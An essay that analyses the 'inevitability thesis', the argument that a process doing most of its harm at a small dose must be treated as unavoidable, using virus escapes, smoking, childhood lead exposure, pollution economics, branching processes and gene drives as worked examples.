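# The inevitability thesis: should a process be treated as unavoidable when a small amount of it already does the worst harm?

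## The argument and its premises

The inevitability thesis is the claim that people should assume a process will occur if even a small amount of it causes the worst harm, because no policy can keep the amount at zero. It concerns dangerous processes where doing less hardly reduces the harm.

Suppose that laboratories around the world keep a virus that spreads easily between people and to which nobody is immune. One researcher catches it at work and takes the train home. If the infection takes hold in the city, the resulting pandemic will reach mostly the same people as if ten researchers had caught it, only a little more slowly. A government that cut escapes from ten to one would therefore have gained almost nothing. Only preventing every escape would have helped, and every laboratory in every country would have to keep doing so for as long as anyone keeps the virus. Someone who reasons this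 way may conclude that the pandemic is coming and that the sensible course is to prepare for it.

In steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A small amount of the process already does most of the harm.
2. So running the process at a reduced scale gives no safety.
3. No feasible policy holds the amount at zero.
4. So the process will occur.
5. So one should act as if it will occur, whatever one does.

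The numbered form is a reconstruction: the argument's relatives in print each contain only part of it.

### The harm curve

Steps 1 and 2 are about the shape of the harm curve, which plots total harm against the amount of the process. If harm is proportional to amount, the curve is a straight line, and cutting the amount by nine tenths removes nine tenths of the harm. A harm curve has early saturation if it reaches most of its maximum at a small amount and is nearly flat from there.

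In an invented example, harm follows the curve H = x / (x + 0.01), where x is the amount as a share of full scale and H is the harm, with a ceiling of 1. At full scale H is 0.99. At a tenth of full scale it is still 0.91, so cutting the amount by nine tenths removes only about 8% of the harm. Halving the harm would require a cut to about a hundredth of full scale. Partial execution means running a process at reduced scale in the hope of reducing harm. It is an ordinary precaution when harm rises in proportion to the amount, but on this curve it gives up most of the process's benefit and leaves nearly all of the harm.

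Strictly, "no safety" is too strong even here, because 8% is more than nothing and the curve falls steeply near zero. The phrase is true only of a curve that jumps to its maximum at the first unit. The virus comes close to this if the units are escapes.

But a government controls the amount of work that can lead to escapes, not the number of escapes, and cutting that work can greatly reduce the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability). Suppose a hundred laboratories each have a one in ten thousand chance per year of letting the virus out. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then about 1%. If ninety of the laboratories close, it falls to about 0.1%. A pandemic would be just as bad but a tenth as likely, so the expected harm falls by roughly nine tenths, as it would on the straight line. The same cut achieves much less only when the danger is already very high. With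 a hundred thousand such laboratories, about ten escapes would be expected each year, and closing nine in ten laboratories would still leave about a 63% chance of at least one.

So step 2 follows from step 1 only if the quantity people reduce is the same quantity at which the harm saturates. Someone who shows that a single escape is enough to do the worst harm, and concludes that closing laboratories is useless, has switched from the number of escapes to the number of laboratories.

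### The forecast and the advice

Step 4 is the predictive claim that the process will occur, and step 5 is the practical claim that one should act as if it will occur whatever one does. A person can hold either claim without the other. For example, a doctor who is sure that influenza will reach the town next winter still vaccinates, and a household can buy a fire extinguisher without predicting a fire.

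The predictive claim depends on step 3, which is ambiguous. "No feasible policy holds the amount at zero" may mean that no feasible policy guarantees zero. That is true of almost any danger, but it doesn't imply that the amount will rise above zero. Nobody can guarantee that a given laboratory will never leak, yet it may close after forty years without a leak. Step 3 may instead mean that the amount will rise above zero under every feasible policy. The forecast then follows, but only because the premise already contains it, so the premise needs its own evidence. That evidence might be a count of the opportunities and years over which one occurrence somewhere becomes nearly certain. It might also be a general thesis about invention, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's completion conjecture, that humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities unless scientific and technological effort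 effectively ceases.

Steps 1 and 2 contribute nothing to the forecast, because the shape of a virus's harm curve doesn't affect whether the virus escapes. The shape matters for the advice because it rules out the usual compromise when a ban looks hopeless, which is to reduce the amount. But the shape is also a reason against the advice. If the first escape causes nearly all the loss, keeping the number of escapes at zero for another year avoids nearly all the loss for that year, which is a reason to try harder at prevention (spending that lowers the chance of harm).

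"Will occur" is imprecise. It can mean that the event is certain, or that it is very likely, in which case someone should be able to give a probability and a period, such as 90% by the end of the century. It can also mean that planners assume the event will happen, which is a decision to prepare for a possibility and not an estimate of its probability. That decision can be good even when the probability is 5%, if the loss would be enormous and planning takes few resources.

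Pandemic forecasts show how much these can differ. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered viruses, using risk estimates from a forecasting tournament. Half of the tournament's 170 participants were subject experts, and half were "superforecasters", generalists with a good record on short-term questions. They debated for many hours and then revised their answers. One question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the probability at 0.25% by 2030 and 4% by 2100, while the median expert put it at 1.22% and 10.25%. For non-engineered pathogens, the medians by 2100 were 3.62% for superforecasters and 8.14% for experts.

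One per cent of humanity is more than eighty million people, and a 4% chance of losing them is ample reason to make plans, but it does not support the claim that this "will occur". Clancy regards these forecasts as the best currently available, without taking them to be correct. The experts and superforecasters plainly disagree, but neither group's forecast came close to certainty.

A defender of the thesis can reply that the question was about a catastrophe, and that an escape alone is much more likely. That is surely right, but many escapes would die out or cause an outbreak that doctors contain. The argument works only if the same event is both likely and terrible, so the defender cannot use the probability of a leak for step 4 and the death toll of a pandemic for step 1.

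The words "whatever one does" make step 5 an even stronger claim. Taken literally, they imply that every precaution is pointless, as in the ancient idle argument. They could also be loose advice to have a plan ready in case prevention fails, which hardly anyone would oppose.

### Other claims with the same name

Writers have used the name "inevitability thesis" for several claims that differ from this one. The best known, attributed to the media scholar Daniel Chandler, is that once people introduce a technology, its development is inevitable. Chandler (1995), in *Technological or Media Determinism*, discussed this idea as "the technological imperative", the assumption that technological developments "once under way, are unstoppable". He did not adopt the idea himself, but noted that its supporters point to simultaneous invention, where people in widely separated places invent the same device.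 He countered that people do not always develop what is technically possible and sometimes reject what they have developed.

Chandler also distinguished several meanings of the imperative. Its adherents may infer from the fact that people can do something that people ought to do it, that they must do it as an operational requirement, or that they eventually will. Only the last is a forecast. The inference from "can" to "ought" resembles the move from step 4 to step 5, and needs an extra premise about as much.

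The inevitability thesis is about whether the first small amount of a process ever occurs. The technological imperative, by contrast, applies to technologies that are already under way, and it covers useful and harmless inventions as much as dangerous ones. It includes no premise about how harm changes with the amount of a technology.

Technological determinism is also a different claim, although Chandler remarked that some critics use the term for the imperative itself. In its usual sense, it is the theory that technology is the main cause of social change, and that institutions and habits of mind follow. A determinist about printing has a view of what the press did to Europe, but need not have one on whether anyone could have stopped it. The inevitability thesis could be true even if technology determined nothing of importance, because it requires only that many people are each free to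 refrain and that one of them doesn't. It also applies to infections, which are not technologies.

A third claim under the name is that any amount of central control leads inevitably to totalitarianism. Readers of *The Road to Serfdom* have attributed this thesis to its author, the economist Friedrich Hayek, but whether he held so strong a view is disputed. *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State* (Caldwell, 2010) objects to Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail's reading that Hayek thought any welfare state must end in totalitarianism. In a passage reproduced in the Crooked Timber blog post *Hayek and the Welfare State, Yet Again* (2012), Hayek conceded that six years of socialist government in England had produced nothing like a totalitarian state, but denied that this disproved his thesis. Perhaps it didn't, but if a claim of inevitability sets no time limit, no number of contrary years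 can disprove it, because the outcome could still happen later. Step 4 has the same weakness until someone specifies a period.

The thesis attributed to Hayek is a slippery-slope argument. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defined a slippery slope as a situation in which decision A, which one may find appealing, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which one opposes. In his running example, A is gun registration and B is gun confiscation. Registration takes nobody's gun away, so for someone who objects to confiscation, the harm comes later, through a mechanism that one can examine. For instance, the police can use the register to decide which houses to search, which makes confiscation easier.

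Under early saturation there is no B to wait for, because the small amount does the harm. Volokh suggested that a firm barrier further down the slope, such as a constitutional right that permits small burdens and forbids large ones, can make the first step safe to take. But under early saturation, a barrier that allows one escape and prevents ten would do almost nothing to reduce the harm.

The virus fits this contrast even though one infected researcher is a small misfortune and the deaths come later. On Volokh's slope, the later harm happens only if other people decide on B, and they may decline. An infection is a self-spreading process, meaning one that grows on its own after a small start, so the later cases don't require anyone's decision.

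The two arguments are similar in one respect. Volokh held that whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw a line between A and B matters much more than whether one could draw it in principle. Likewise, a government may be quite capable of keeping its own laboratories at zero, but step 3 is about what other people will do.

### Von Neumann's version

The early work closest to this argument is *Can we survive technology?*, an essay in *Fortune* magazine by the mathematician John von Neumann (1955). He argued that industrial societies had long absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory, and that they were now running out of it. Nuclear weapons could already reach everywhere, and he expected control of the climate to have the same reach.

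He then argued against what he called a "pseudosolution", the suppression of particular harmful technologies, in a passage that Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints. He held that the parts of technology and its underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, suppressing any one of them would require ending all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques also lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence he cited military secrecy, which in his experience kept classified science separate from open science for perhaps five years. Because the harmful techniques have military uses, anyone who broke a ban would gain an advantage over those who kept it, so a ban would have to be worldwide. But an authority able to enforce it worldwide would show that nations had already settled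 their quarrels, so it could hardly be the means of settling them.

He thought the most important consideration was cultural. Prohibiting invention went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and he could imagine people accepting it only if the disasters they feared had already happened. If early saturation also holds, restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or use a technology when one could, would become politically possible only after the first occurrence, when most of the harm was done.

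All of this supports step 3. Von Neumann did not argue for steps 1 and 2 in general, though he thought even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could be decisive before anyone devised a countermeasure. He also did not reach step 5. He preferred abolishing war to prohibiting technology, but doubted that war would be abolished, and in the text that Fabius Maximus reprints he settled for a long series of small, correct decisions. He asked for "patience, flexibility, intelligence", which assumes that conduct still affects the outcome.

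Von Neumann's own forecasting gives reason for caution about step 4. He wrote that intervention in the climate would probably come within a few decades, on a scale difficult to imagine, and that once such possibilities become actual "they will be exploited". More than sixty years later, Fabius Maximus commented that science was still nowhere near the understanding of the atmosphere that von Neumann had expected soon. His argument depended more than he allowed for on the condition "once such possibilities become actual".

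Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the half decade of successful secrecy. The forum post *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann* takes him to believe that any attempt to favour safe technologies over dangerous ones is doomed, and disagrees. Clancy read him as granting that such an attempt could work for several years, and replied that those years might be very valuable if advanced AI arrived soon and helped to produce defences against engineered viruses. Von Neumann had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that a few years' lead may be enough for a military secret, but that the separation of harmful from useful technology would have to last. Whether it would have to last depends on whether a defence is on the way, and the five steps cannot take this into account because they distinguish only between zero and more than zero.

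## Harms that are greatest at the first small dose

How much difference there is between zero and a small amount depends on the harm curve. Let q be the amount of some process, and let the harm be

H(q) = 100q / (q + 1).

This is the invented curve from the virus discussion in larger units, so that q = 1 is a hundredth of full scale. The harm is 50 at q = 1, 90.9 at q = 10 and 95.2 at q = 20, and it approaches 100 but never reaches it. Halving the amount from 20 to 10 therefore reduces the harm by about 4. Going from 20 to 1 reduces it by about 45, and removing the last unit reduces it by another 50.

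For someone who starts at 20, moderate cuts reduce the harm only slightly, and most of the reduction comes late, as the amount is cut to zero. A programme that has cut the amount by three quarters, from 20 to 5, has reduced the harm only from 95 to 83. A government that judged the programme at that point might abandon it just before the larger gains began.

A policy can still help without reducing the amount to exactly zero. At q = 0.1 the harm is 9.1, so a policy that cuts q from 20 to 0.1 removes about nine tenths of the harm. This weakens the argument at step 3, because a government that cannot hold the amount at zero may still be able to hold it at 0.1.

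### Cigarettes and heart disease

If the extra risk of heart disease rose in proportion to the number of cigarettes smoked, someone who smoked one a day would have a twentieth of the extra risk of someone who smoked twenty. Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke* by pooling 141 cohort studies, which record people's habits and then track who falls ill over the following years. For each published report, they fitted a curve of risk against cigarettes per day and used it to estimate relative risks, which express smokers' risk as a multiple of the risk for people who never smoked.

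| Cigarettes a day | Relative risk of heart disease, men | Relative risk of heart disease, women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 2.04 | 2.84 |

The excess risk is the part of the relative risk above 1. Men who smoked one cigarette a day had 46% of the excess risk of men who smoked twenty, and women had 31%. At five a day the shares were 57% and 43%. Heavy smokers tend to have worse diets and more body fat, which could distort the comparison. In the studies that allowed for several such differences, the shares at one a day were higher, at 53% for men and 38% for women. Some heavy smokers may have said they smoked very little, but Hackshaw and colleagues calculated that even if this accounted for half the excess risk at one a day, the remainder would be several times the expected 5%.

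These curves don't show what happens between zero and one cigarette, because the team fitted them only to smokers to avoid forcing the line through the origin. As a check, they used a large American Cancer Society study whose smooth curve covers the gap. On that curve, even a twelfth of a cigarette a day raises the risk of cardiovascular disease by about a quarter. Secondhand smoke also provides evidence on very low doses. *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke* estimates a relative risk of heart disease of 1.26, but rates the evidence as weak and gives 8% as a conservative minimum for the increase.

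Lung cancer has a quite different curve. In a study of 42,722 people that Hackshaw and colleagues cite, men who smoked one to four cigarettes a day had 63% of the excess heart-disease risk of those who smoked 20 to 24, but 6% of the excess lung-cancer risk. That 6% is almost exactly what it would be if the risk rose in a straight line with the number of cigarettes. So step 1 can be true for one harm of a process and false for another, and anyone who asserts it has to name the harm.

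Three large cohort studies, in Denmark, Norway and South Korea, came close to testing partial execution directly, because they included heavy smokers who cut down without quitting. In one cohort of 19,423 adults, those who at least halved their smoking had no measurable reduction in heart-disease risk (1.06 times that of those who carried on), while quitters had 0.67 times the risk. But those who cut down had only 0.44 times the lung cancer risk. In the largest cohort, of 475,734 adults, heavy smokers who went below ten cigarettes a day had 0.92 times the heart-disease risk of those who carried on, and quitters had 0.43 times the risk.

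On the pooled curve for men, going from twenty cigarettes to ten should lower the risk by about 15%, so cutting down seems to have helped even less than the curve predicts. But these smokers weren't randomly assigned to cut down, and some may have done so because they already felt ill. All of them had also smoked heavily for years, and the curve relates risk only to present consumption.

Hackshaw and colleagues concluded that smokers need to quit completely, rather than cut down, to avoid most of the risk of heart disease and stroke. More recent data support this advice. *Association between cigarette smoking status, intensity, and cessation duration with long-term incidence* (Tasdighi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combined 22 cohorts with 323,826 adults, nearly all in the United States. For men and women together, the relative risk of heart disease was 1.48 at up to one cigarette a day, 1.51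 at two to five, 2.18 at 16 to 20 and 2.32 above 20. The lowest group had only 1,423 people, so its figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.78). Tasdighi and colleagues also wanted the main public health message to be quitting early rather than smoking less.

Still, cigarettes are only a moderate example of early saturation. Smoking one a day gives men a little under half of the excess risk of smoking twenty, and women about a third. Risk also keeps rising with consumption. *Smoking as a Risk Factor for Cardiovascular Disease in Females and Males* reports a natural experiment based on inherited differences in how much people smoke. Each step up a five-step scale of daily consumption raised the odds of heart disease by 61% in women and 31% in men.

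Smoking is very different from the virus, as a further finding by Tasdighi and colleagues shows. Former smokers with up to five pack-years had no significant excess of any of the nine outcomes, which included heart attacks, strokes and death. One pack-year is twenty cigarettes a day for a year, so five pack-years is about 36,500 cigarettes. The study could have missed a modest excess, but the first cigarette plainly doesn't do half the harm. The "small amount" in the table is smoked every day, usually for many years, and a smoker can stop at any point and recover much of the loss. The inevitability thesis requires a process in which one occurrence is enough.

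### Lead and children's intelligence

Nobody can avoid lead entirely, because it is already in soil, house dust and water. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. Researchers had followed the children from birth or infancy, measured their blood lead several times and tested their IQ, in most places between the ages of about five and seven. The main analysis used the blood sample taken nearest to the IQ test and adjusted for the study site, the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and a score for how stimulating the home was.

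In children, a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points. The further loss was 1.9 points from 10 to 20 micrograms and 1.1 points from 20 to 30. The loss per microgram was about 0.5 points in the lowest range, 0.2 in the middle and 0.1 at the top.

The fitted curve is logarithmic, so each doubling of blood lead brings the same loss, about 1.9 points. Strictly, the predicted loss never saturates. The curve also cannot hold down to zero, where it would imply an infinite loss from the first trace of lead. It describes children within the measured range, few of whom had very low levels.

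How steeply the harm rises at low lead levels is less certain than the harm itself. Among the 103 children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 micrograms per deciliter, each additional microgram was associated with a loss of 2.94 IQ points, compared with 0.16 for the other 1,230. When Lanphear and colleagues divided the children at 10 micrograms instead, the losses were 0.80 and 0.13 points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

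Critics have questioned both the shape of the curve relating blood lead to IQ and its cause. Bowers and Beck argued that the bend was a statistical artefact. Blood lead has a skewed distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones, while IQ scores follow a bell curve, so they held that a graph of one against the other must bend whatever lead does to the brain. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* answers that straight lines fitted separately to the low and high ranges also differ in slope, a result that doesn't depend on choosing a logarithmic curve. This is a good answer, though it rests on the same small group of children.

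The objection that lead may not be the cause is harder to dismiss. Children with more lead in their blood often have poorer homes and less educated parents, and these also affect test scores. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the team had chosen the blood measure most closely associated with IQ, and that the association might be close partly because of factors that the analysis controlled poorly. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had agreed before the analysis to choose the measure this way, and that Ernhart, originally one of the investigators, had been part of the consensus. Their reply answers the suspicion that they picked the measure after seeing the results, but not the concern about confounding. Van Landingham (2020) reanalysed the data and concluded that confounding factors may exceed or obscure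 the effect of lead below 5 micrograms, but conceded that the limits of the data make predictions at such low doses questionable.

In a 2019 *Erratum*, Lanphear and colleagues also reported that they had mistakenly used only part of the IQ test for the Boston children and entered those children's blood lead values 2 micrograms too high. They reanalysed the data and found small changes. The US Environmental Protection Agency and other investigators had already determined that the errors did not alter the scientific conclusions.

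Policy moved towards removing lead altogether. Before 1970, doctors in the United States considered a child's exposure excessive only at 60 micrograms or more. Officials lowered that threshold to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. CDC's *Blood Lead Levels in Children Aged 1–5 Years* (2013) stated that no safe level in children had been identified. Lanphear and colleagues called for a ban on all nonessential uses of lead and for lower limits in air, dust, soil, water and consumer products. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* also concludes from the lack of a safe level that health workers should find children at risk before exposure rather than after.

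Average blood lead in the United States fell from 17.1 to 2.0 micrograms, according to *Testing the Dose–Response Specification in Epidemiology*. Much of the fall came from the introduction of catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins, so cars fitted with them needed unleaded petrol. On the curve that Lanphear and colleagues fitted, this fall corresponds to a gain of nearly 6 IQ points per child, even though average blood lead never reached zero. The earliest reductions brought the smallest gain per microgram, but they were necessary to reach the lower levels, where each further reduction brought the largest gain. Someone who saw how little partial cuts achieved at high levels, and therefore treated lead in the environment as unavoidable, would have given up nearly all of that gain.

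### Two best amounts

People who advise smokers to quit assume that the pleasure of smoking does not outweigh the harm of the disease it causes. Many harmful processes produce something more valuable than that pleasure, and how much of such a process there should be depends on this benefit as well as on how the harm varies with the dose.

Economists usually propose taxing each unit at its marginal damage, the harm that one more unit does. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, noted that this had rarely been feasible because nobody could measure marginal damage. If the first units do the most harm, the tax can fail even when marginal damage is measured perfectly.

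In the textbook case, marginal damage rises with the amount. The first smoke from a factory hardly bothers anyone, later smoke does more harm, and the best amount is the one at which the benefit of another unit equals its damage. On the curve H(q), marginal damage falls as q increases. It is 100 / (q + 1)², which is 100 at q = 0, 25 at q = 1 and about 0.23 at q = 20.

In 1972, William Baumol and David Bradford showed in *Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set* that if one activity damages another strongly enough, the set of outputs an economy can produce is not convex. Convexity means that if two combinations of outputs are possible, so is any average of them. Suppose a town can have either a smoky power station at full output or a thriving laundry trade. If a little smoke already dirties most of the washing, running the station at half output gives the town half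 the electricity but far less than half the laundry, so the town may do better to choose one or the other.

David Starrett's *Fundamental Nonconvexities in the Theory of Externalities* gives a reason why damage must eventually level off. A laundry harmed by smoke closes once it loses enough money, and further smoke then costs it nothing. The same holds for any victim whose possible losses are limited. A market in which the laundry sells permits to pollute its air also fails, because a closed laundry would be willing to sell an unlimited number at any positive price.

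Starrett's reasoning shows that a harm with an upper limit eventually levels off, but step 1 requires it to level off early. The harm might instead level off late, for example if a town's smoke became heavy before the first laundry closed.

Suppose a firm can run the process at any level from 0 to 20, each unit yields the same benefit, and harm follows H(q). The table gives benefit minus harm for two values of the benefit per unit, to show how falling marginal damage affects the choice of level.

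| Amount | Harm | Net result if each unit yields 4 | Net result if each unit yields 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | −46 | −44 |
| 4 | 80 | −64 | −56 |
| 10 | 91 | −51 | −31 |
| 20 | 95 | −15 | +25 |

In both columns, a small increase from 0 makes matters worse, and so does a small decrease from 20. Each end is therefore a local optimum, and the worst amounts lie between them. The best amount is none when each unit yields a benefit of 4, but the full 20 when each yields 6. The two ends are equally good at a benefit of about 4.76 per unit, which is the total harm at full scale divided by 20.

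A tax equal to marginal damage can leave a process running when the town would be better off without it. Suppose that each unit yields 4 and the firm already runs at 20 units. An official correctly measures the damage from the last unit at 0.23 and sets the tax at that amount per unit. The firm still makes a profit on every unit, so it stays at 20 and pays less than 5 in tax. The process yields 80 in total but causes harm of 95, so stopping it would leave the town better off by 15.

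The official can also make the opposite mistake. If each unit yields 6 and nobody has started, the official finds that the first unit does damage at a rate of 100 and sets the tax at 100. Nobody starts, although running at full scale would have left the town 25 better off. In both cases the official measures the local damage correctly but doesn't compare the totals at zero and at full scale. A charge equal to the whole harm would prevent both mistakes. The firm that earns 80 would close rather than pay 95, and the one that earns 120 would pay and carry on.

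If the amount has no upper limit and each unit keeps its value, "no limit" eventually becomes the best option, because the benefit keeps growing and the harm cannot pass 100. At 4 per unit, that happens once the amount exceeds 24. But few benefits grow without end, and a higher maximum harm changes the answer. If the worst harm is 1,000 instead of 100, each unit must yield more than about 48 before full scale is better than none. It is hard to think of a benefit from the work large enough to outweigh a pandemic that killed a large part of humanity.

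When the first small dose does the most harm, concentrating a process in one place can also reduce the total harm. If two towns each run it at a level of 10, and the harm stays within each town, the total harm is about 182. If one town runs it at 20 and the other doesn't run it, the total is 95. This is a sound reason for industrial zones, but not if the harm spreads between towns or the residents of the chosen town have no say.

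When harm levels off after a small dose, it therefore makes sense to choose either all or nothing, and there is often a strong case for nothing. That pattern of harm gives no reason to expect that people will choose "all". The calculation also assumes that the amount stays where somebody sets it. This is untrue of a gene drive, for example, which is an engineered gene that spreads through a wild population after release. Where the amount does stay where it is set, people sometimes reach zero. Nicotine is addictive and cigarettes are sold almost everywhere, yet in the cohorts that Tasdighi and colleagues combined, former smokers outnumbered current smokers by more than two to one.

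## Processes that spread from a small start

The harm from self-spreading processes, such as infections, can also saturate early, but for a different reason than the harm from smoking. Even if harm is strictly proportional to the number of cases, the final number of cases may hardly depend on the initial number.

### How many starts it takes

The simplest model of such a process is a branching process, in which each case independently causes a random number of new cases, and R is the average number. Suppose each case causes two new cases with probability p and otherwise none, so that R = 2p.

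If R is below 1, every chain of cases dies out. At R = 0.5, one case leads on average to half a case, then a quarter, and so on, for an average total of 1 / (1 − R) = 2 cases, including the first. Ten initial cases lead to an average total of 20. Harm is therefore proportional to the number of initial cases, and partial execution works as well as it does when harm follows a straight line.

If R is above 1, a chain may still die out by bad luck while it is short, but otherwise it keeps growing. Let q be the probability that a chain from one case dies out. That happens if the first case causes no others, or if it causes two and both of their chains die out, so

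q = (1 − p) + pq².

With p = 3/4, R is 1.5 and the equation has the solutions 1/3 and 1. The smaller solution is the extinction probability q, so a single start has a one in three chance of dying out. With several starts, every chain must die out, and the probability of that is q raised to the power of the number of starts. For five starts it is 1/243, or about 0.4%.

| Number of starts | Chance that at least one chain grows, R = 1.1 | Chance that at least one chain grows, R = 1.5 |
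|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 67% |
| 2 | 33% | 89% |
| 3 | 45% | 96% |
| 5 | 63% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 87% | 99.998% |

A growing chain of infection slows down only when it starts running out of people to infect. In the standard epidemic model of a town of a million where everyone mixes with everyone, an infection with R = 1.5 that takes hold reaches about 583,000 people. If ten people bring it in instead of one, the total rises by about ten. The smaller start mainly delays the spread, since a chain that grows by half in each generation takes five to six generations to get from one case to ten.

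In the right-hand column, the expected harm from one start is two thirds of the greatest possible, so cutting ten starts to one removes only the other third. But when R is 1.1, the same cut removes almost four fifths of the expected harm. So "one is enough" fairly describes a process that spreads easily, but not one that can only just spread.

Lowering R, where possible, is much better than reducing the number of starts. If vaccination cuts R by two fifths, from 1.5 to 0.9, one case leads on average to ten cases. Without that cut, one case has a two in three chance of infecting more than half the town. Step 2 of the argument, that running the process at a reduced scale gives no safety, can therefore hold for the number of starts but not for how readily each case spreads.

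### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit. An ordinary gene has an even chance of reaching each offspring, so a rare gene that gives its carriers no advantage tends to stay rare. Many recent drives use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In an animal with one copy of such a drive, called a homing drive, the drive cuts the ordinary version of the gene on the matching chromosome, and the cell often repairs the break by copying the drive into it. The animal then passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

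Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, modelled what would happen if a few animals carrying a gene drive escaped. P is the probability that the cell copies the drive, and f is the carrier's fitness, meaning its reproductive success compared with a wild animal's. In a stable population, each animal has two surviving offspring on average, and a rare ordinary gene reaches one of them. A drive reaches f(1 + P) of them. This number is the drive's R, and the drive spreads from rarity if R is above 1. In the systems reported by then, P ranged from 0.37 to 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive could reduce its carriers' fitness by a quarter and still spread.

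Some researchers had hoped that resistance would prevent this. When a cell repairs the cut without copying the drive, it usually leaves a mutation that the drive can no longer cut. If the drive harms its carriers, resistant animals replace them over time. Noble and colleagues agreed that resistance would eventually displace the drive, but wanted to know how far the drive would spread first. They simulated 500 animals mating at random and released 15 fairly typical escapees, each with two copies of a drive that reduced fitness by 10%. At P = 0.5, the drive reached an average of about 35% of all copies of the gene before it declined. Even at P = 0.15, the drive and the resistant mutations it created permanently altered most of the population on average.

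Small releases ended in one of two ways, as the branching process would suggest. The drive either vanished almost at once or rose to roughly the level it reached after a large release. Early loss quickly became rarer as more animals were released, and releasing ten nearly guaranteed an invasion. The drive's typical peak was much the same in simulated populations of up to 10,000.

The team also divided the 500 animals into five linked populations of 100 and released 15 drive carriers into one of them. If an animal moved between populations only once every two generations on average, a moderately efficient drive was virtually certain to invade at least one other population. The drive stayed in the original population only when migration was extremely rare.

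A release of ten is not enough for every species. Chance has a larger effect where each mating produces many surviving young. Noble and colleagues calculated that a species with 100 surviving offspring per mating would need a release of about 258, and a malaria mosquito with about ten surviving offspring would need about 33. Resistance that already exists in the wild also limits the spread, but in the model more than half of the gene copies had to be resistant to keep the drive's average peak below 10%. A survey of flour beetles that the team cites found resistance of about 10% on average and 37.5% at most. The model leaves out local ecology and the possibility that laboratory animals mate poorly with wild ones. It also covers only drives that alter a population, not those that suppress one, which might wipe out their hosts, and themselves, before reaching another population.

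A report by the US National Academies had tentatively endorsed contained field trials as a stage in testing gene drives. Noble and colleagues warned that a drive released in such a trial could spread to other populations and across borders, even from an apparently isolated island. They concluded that self-spreading drives are best suited to purposes such as malaria prevention, where the aim is to reach every wild population of the species.

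The model measures the spread of a gene, so these results don't show that a small release does great harm. The researchers who built it thought most laboratory drives were unlikely to cause ecological changes. They worried more that an unauthorised release would turn the public against gene drives and delay work that could save millions of lives. Their results therefore support step 1 only for a drive that does serious harm wherever it spreads.

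A small amount of a self-spreading process can sometimes do the worst harm. New Zealand announced a programme in 2016 to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, discussed the danger that a self-spreading gene drive built for such a purpose would escape. Possums are a destructive invader in New Zealand, but they are native to Australia, where a drive that removed them would be a disaster for conservation.

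### Drives that should stay local

Engineers have tried to change R itself. Laboratories can already do so by giving a gene drive a target that exists only in their own animals. If the drive escapes, it has nothing to cut in wild animals and passes to half of its carrier's offspring, like any other gene. A drive meant for outdoor use has to spread in one place without spreading in the next.

A threshold-dependent gene drive spreads only after it makes up more than a certain share of the population. Underdominance can create such a threshold. Animals with one drive copy and one ordinary copy do worse than animals with two of the same kind, so whichever version is rare declines, because nearly all its copies are in these weaker mixed animals. In the simplest case, where both pure types do equally well, the threshold is one half, so changing a population of 1,000 takes a release of more than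 1,000 animals. If a few dozen drive animals stray into a neighbouring population of that size, the drive dies out there.

This reverses the harm curve of a homing drive, because small releases are the safe ones. A release up to the threshold has almost no lasting effect, but with a larger one the drive spreads through the population.

According to *Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives* (2018), researchers have built underdominance drives that worked in laboratory populations. In *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (2020), Champer, Kim and colleagues modelled another family of drives with such thresholds. These drives disrupt an essential gene and carry a working replacement, so offspring that inherit the damage without the drive tend to die. Champer and colleagues expected them to be easier to confine and less prone to resistance.

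A high threshold makes a drive costly to use, because someone has to breed and release many animals. It also protects a neighbouring population less well where many animals migrate, because steady migration could push that population over the threshold.

Daisy-chain drives are an attempt to avoid the large release. Noble, Min and colleagues (2019), in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, proposed splitting a drive into separate elements, each of which spreads only with the help of the one before it. In a chain of three, C helps B to spread, B helps A, and nothing helps C. If C reduces its carriers' fitness by a tenth, it falls to about an eighth of its initial share within twenty generations. B then loses its advantage, and later A does. R is above 1 at first and drops below 1 as C and then B become rare.

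In theory, a daisy-chain gene drive allows a fairly small release with a temporary and mostly local effect. But the chain has to work well while it lasts, because one that breaks early may never change its target population. Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Daisy-chain gene drives*, note that the chain's elements stay together only under ideal conditions. They modelled populations linked by migration under less ideal conditions, including resistance, harm to carriers and drives that often fail to cut.

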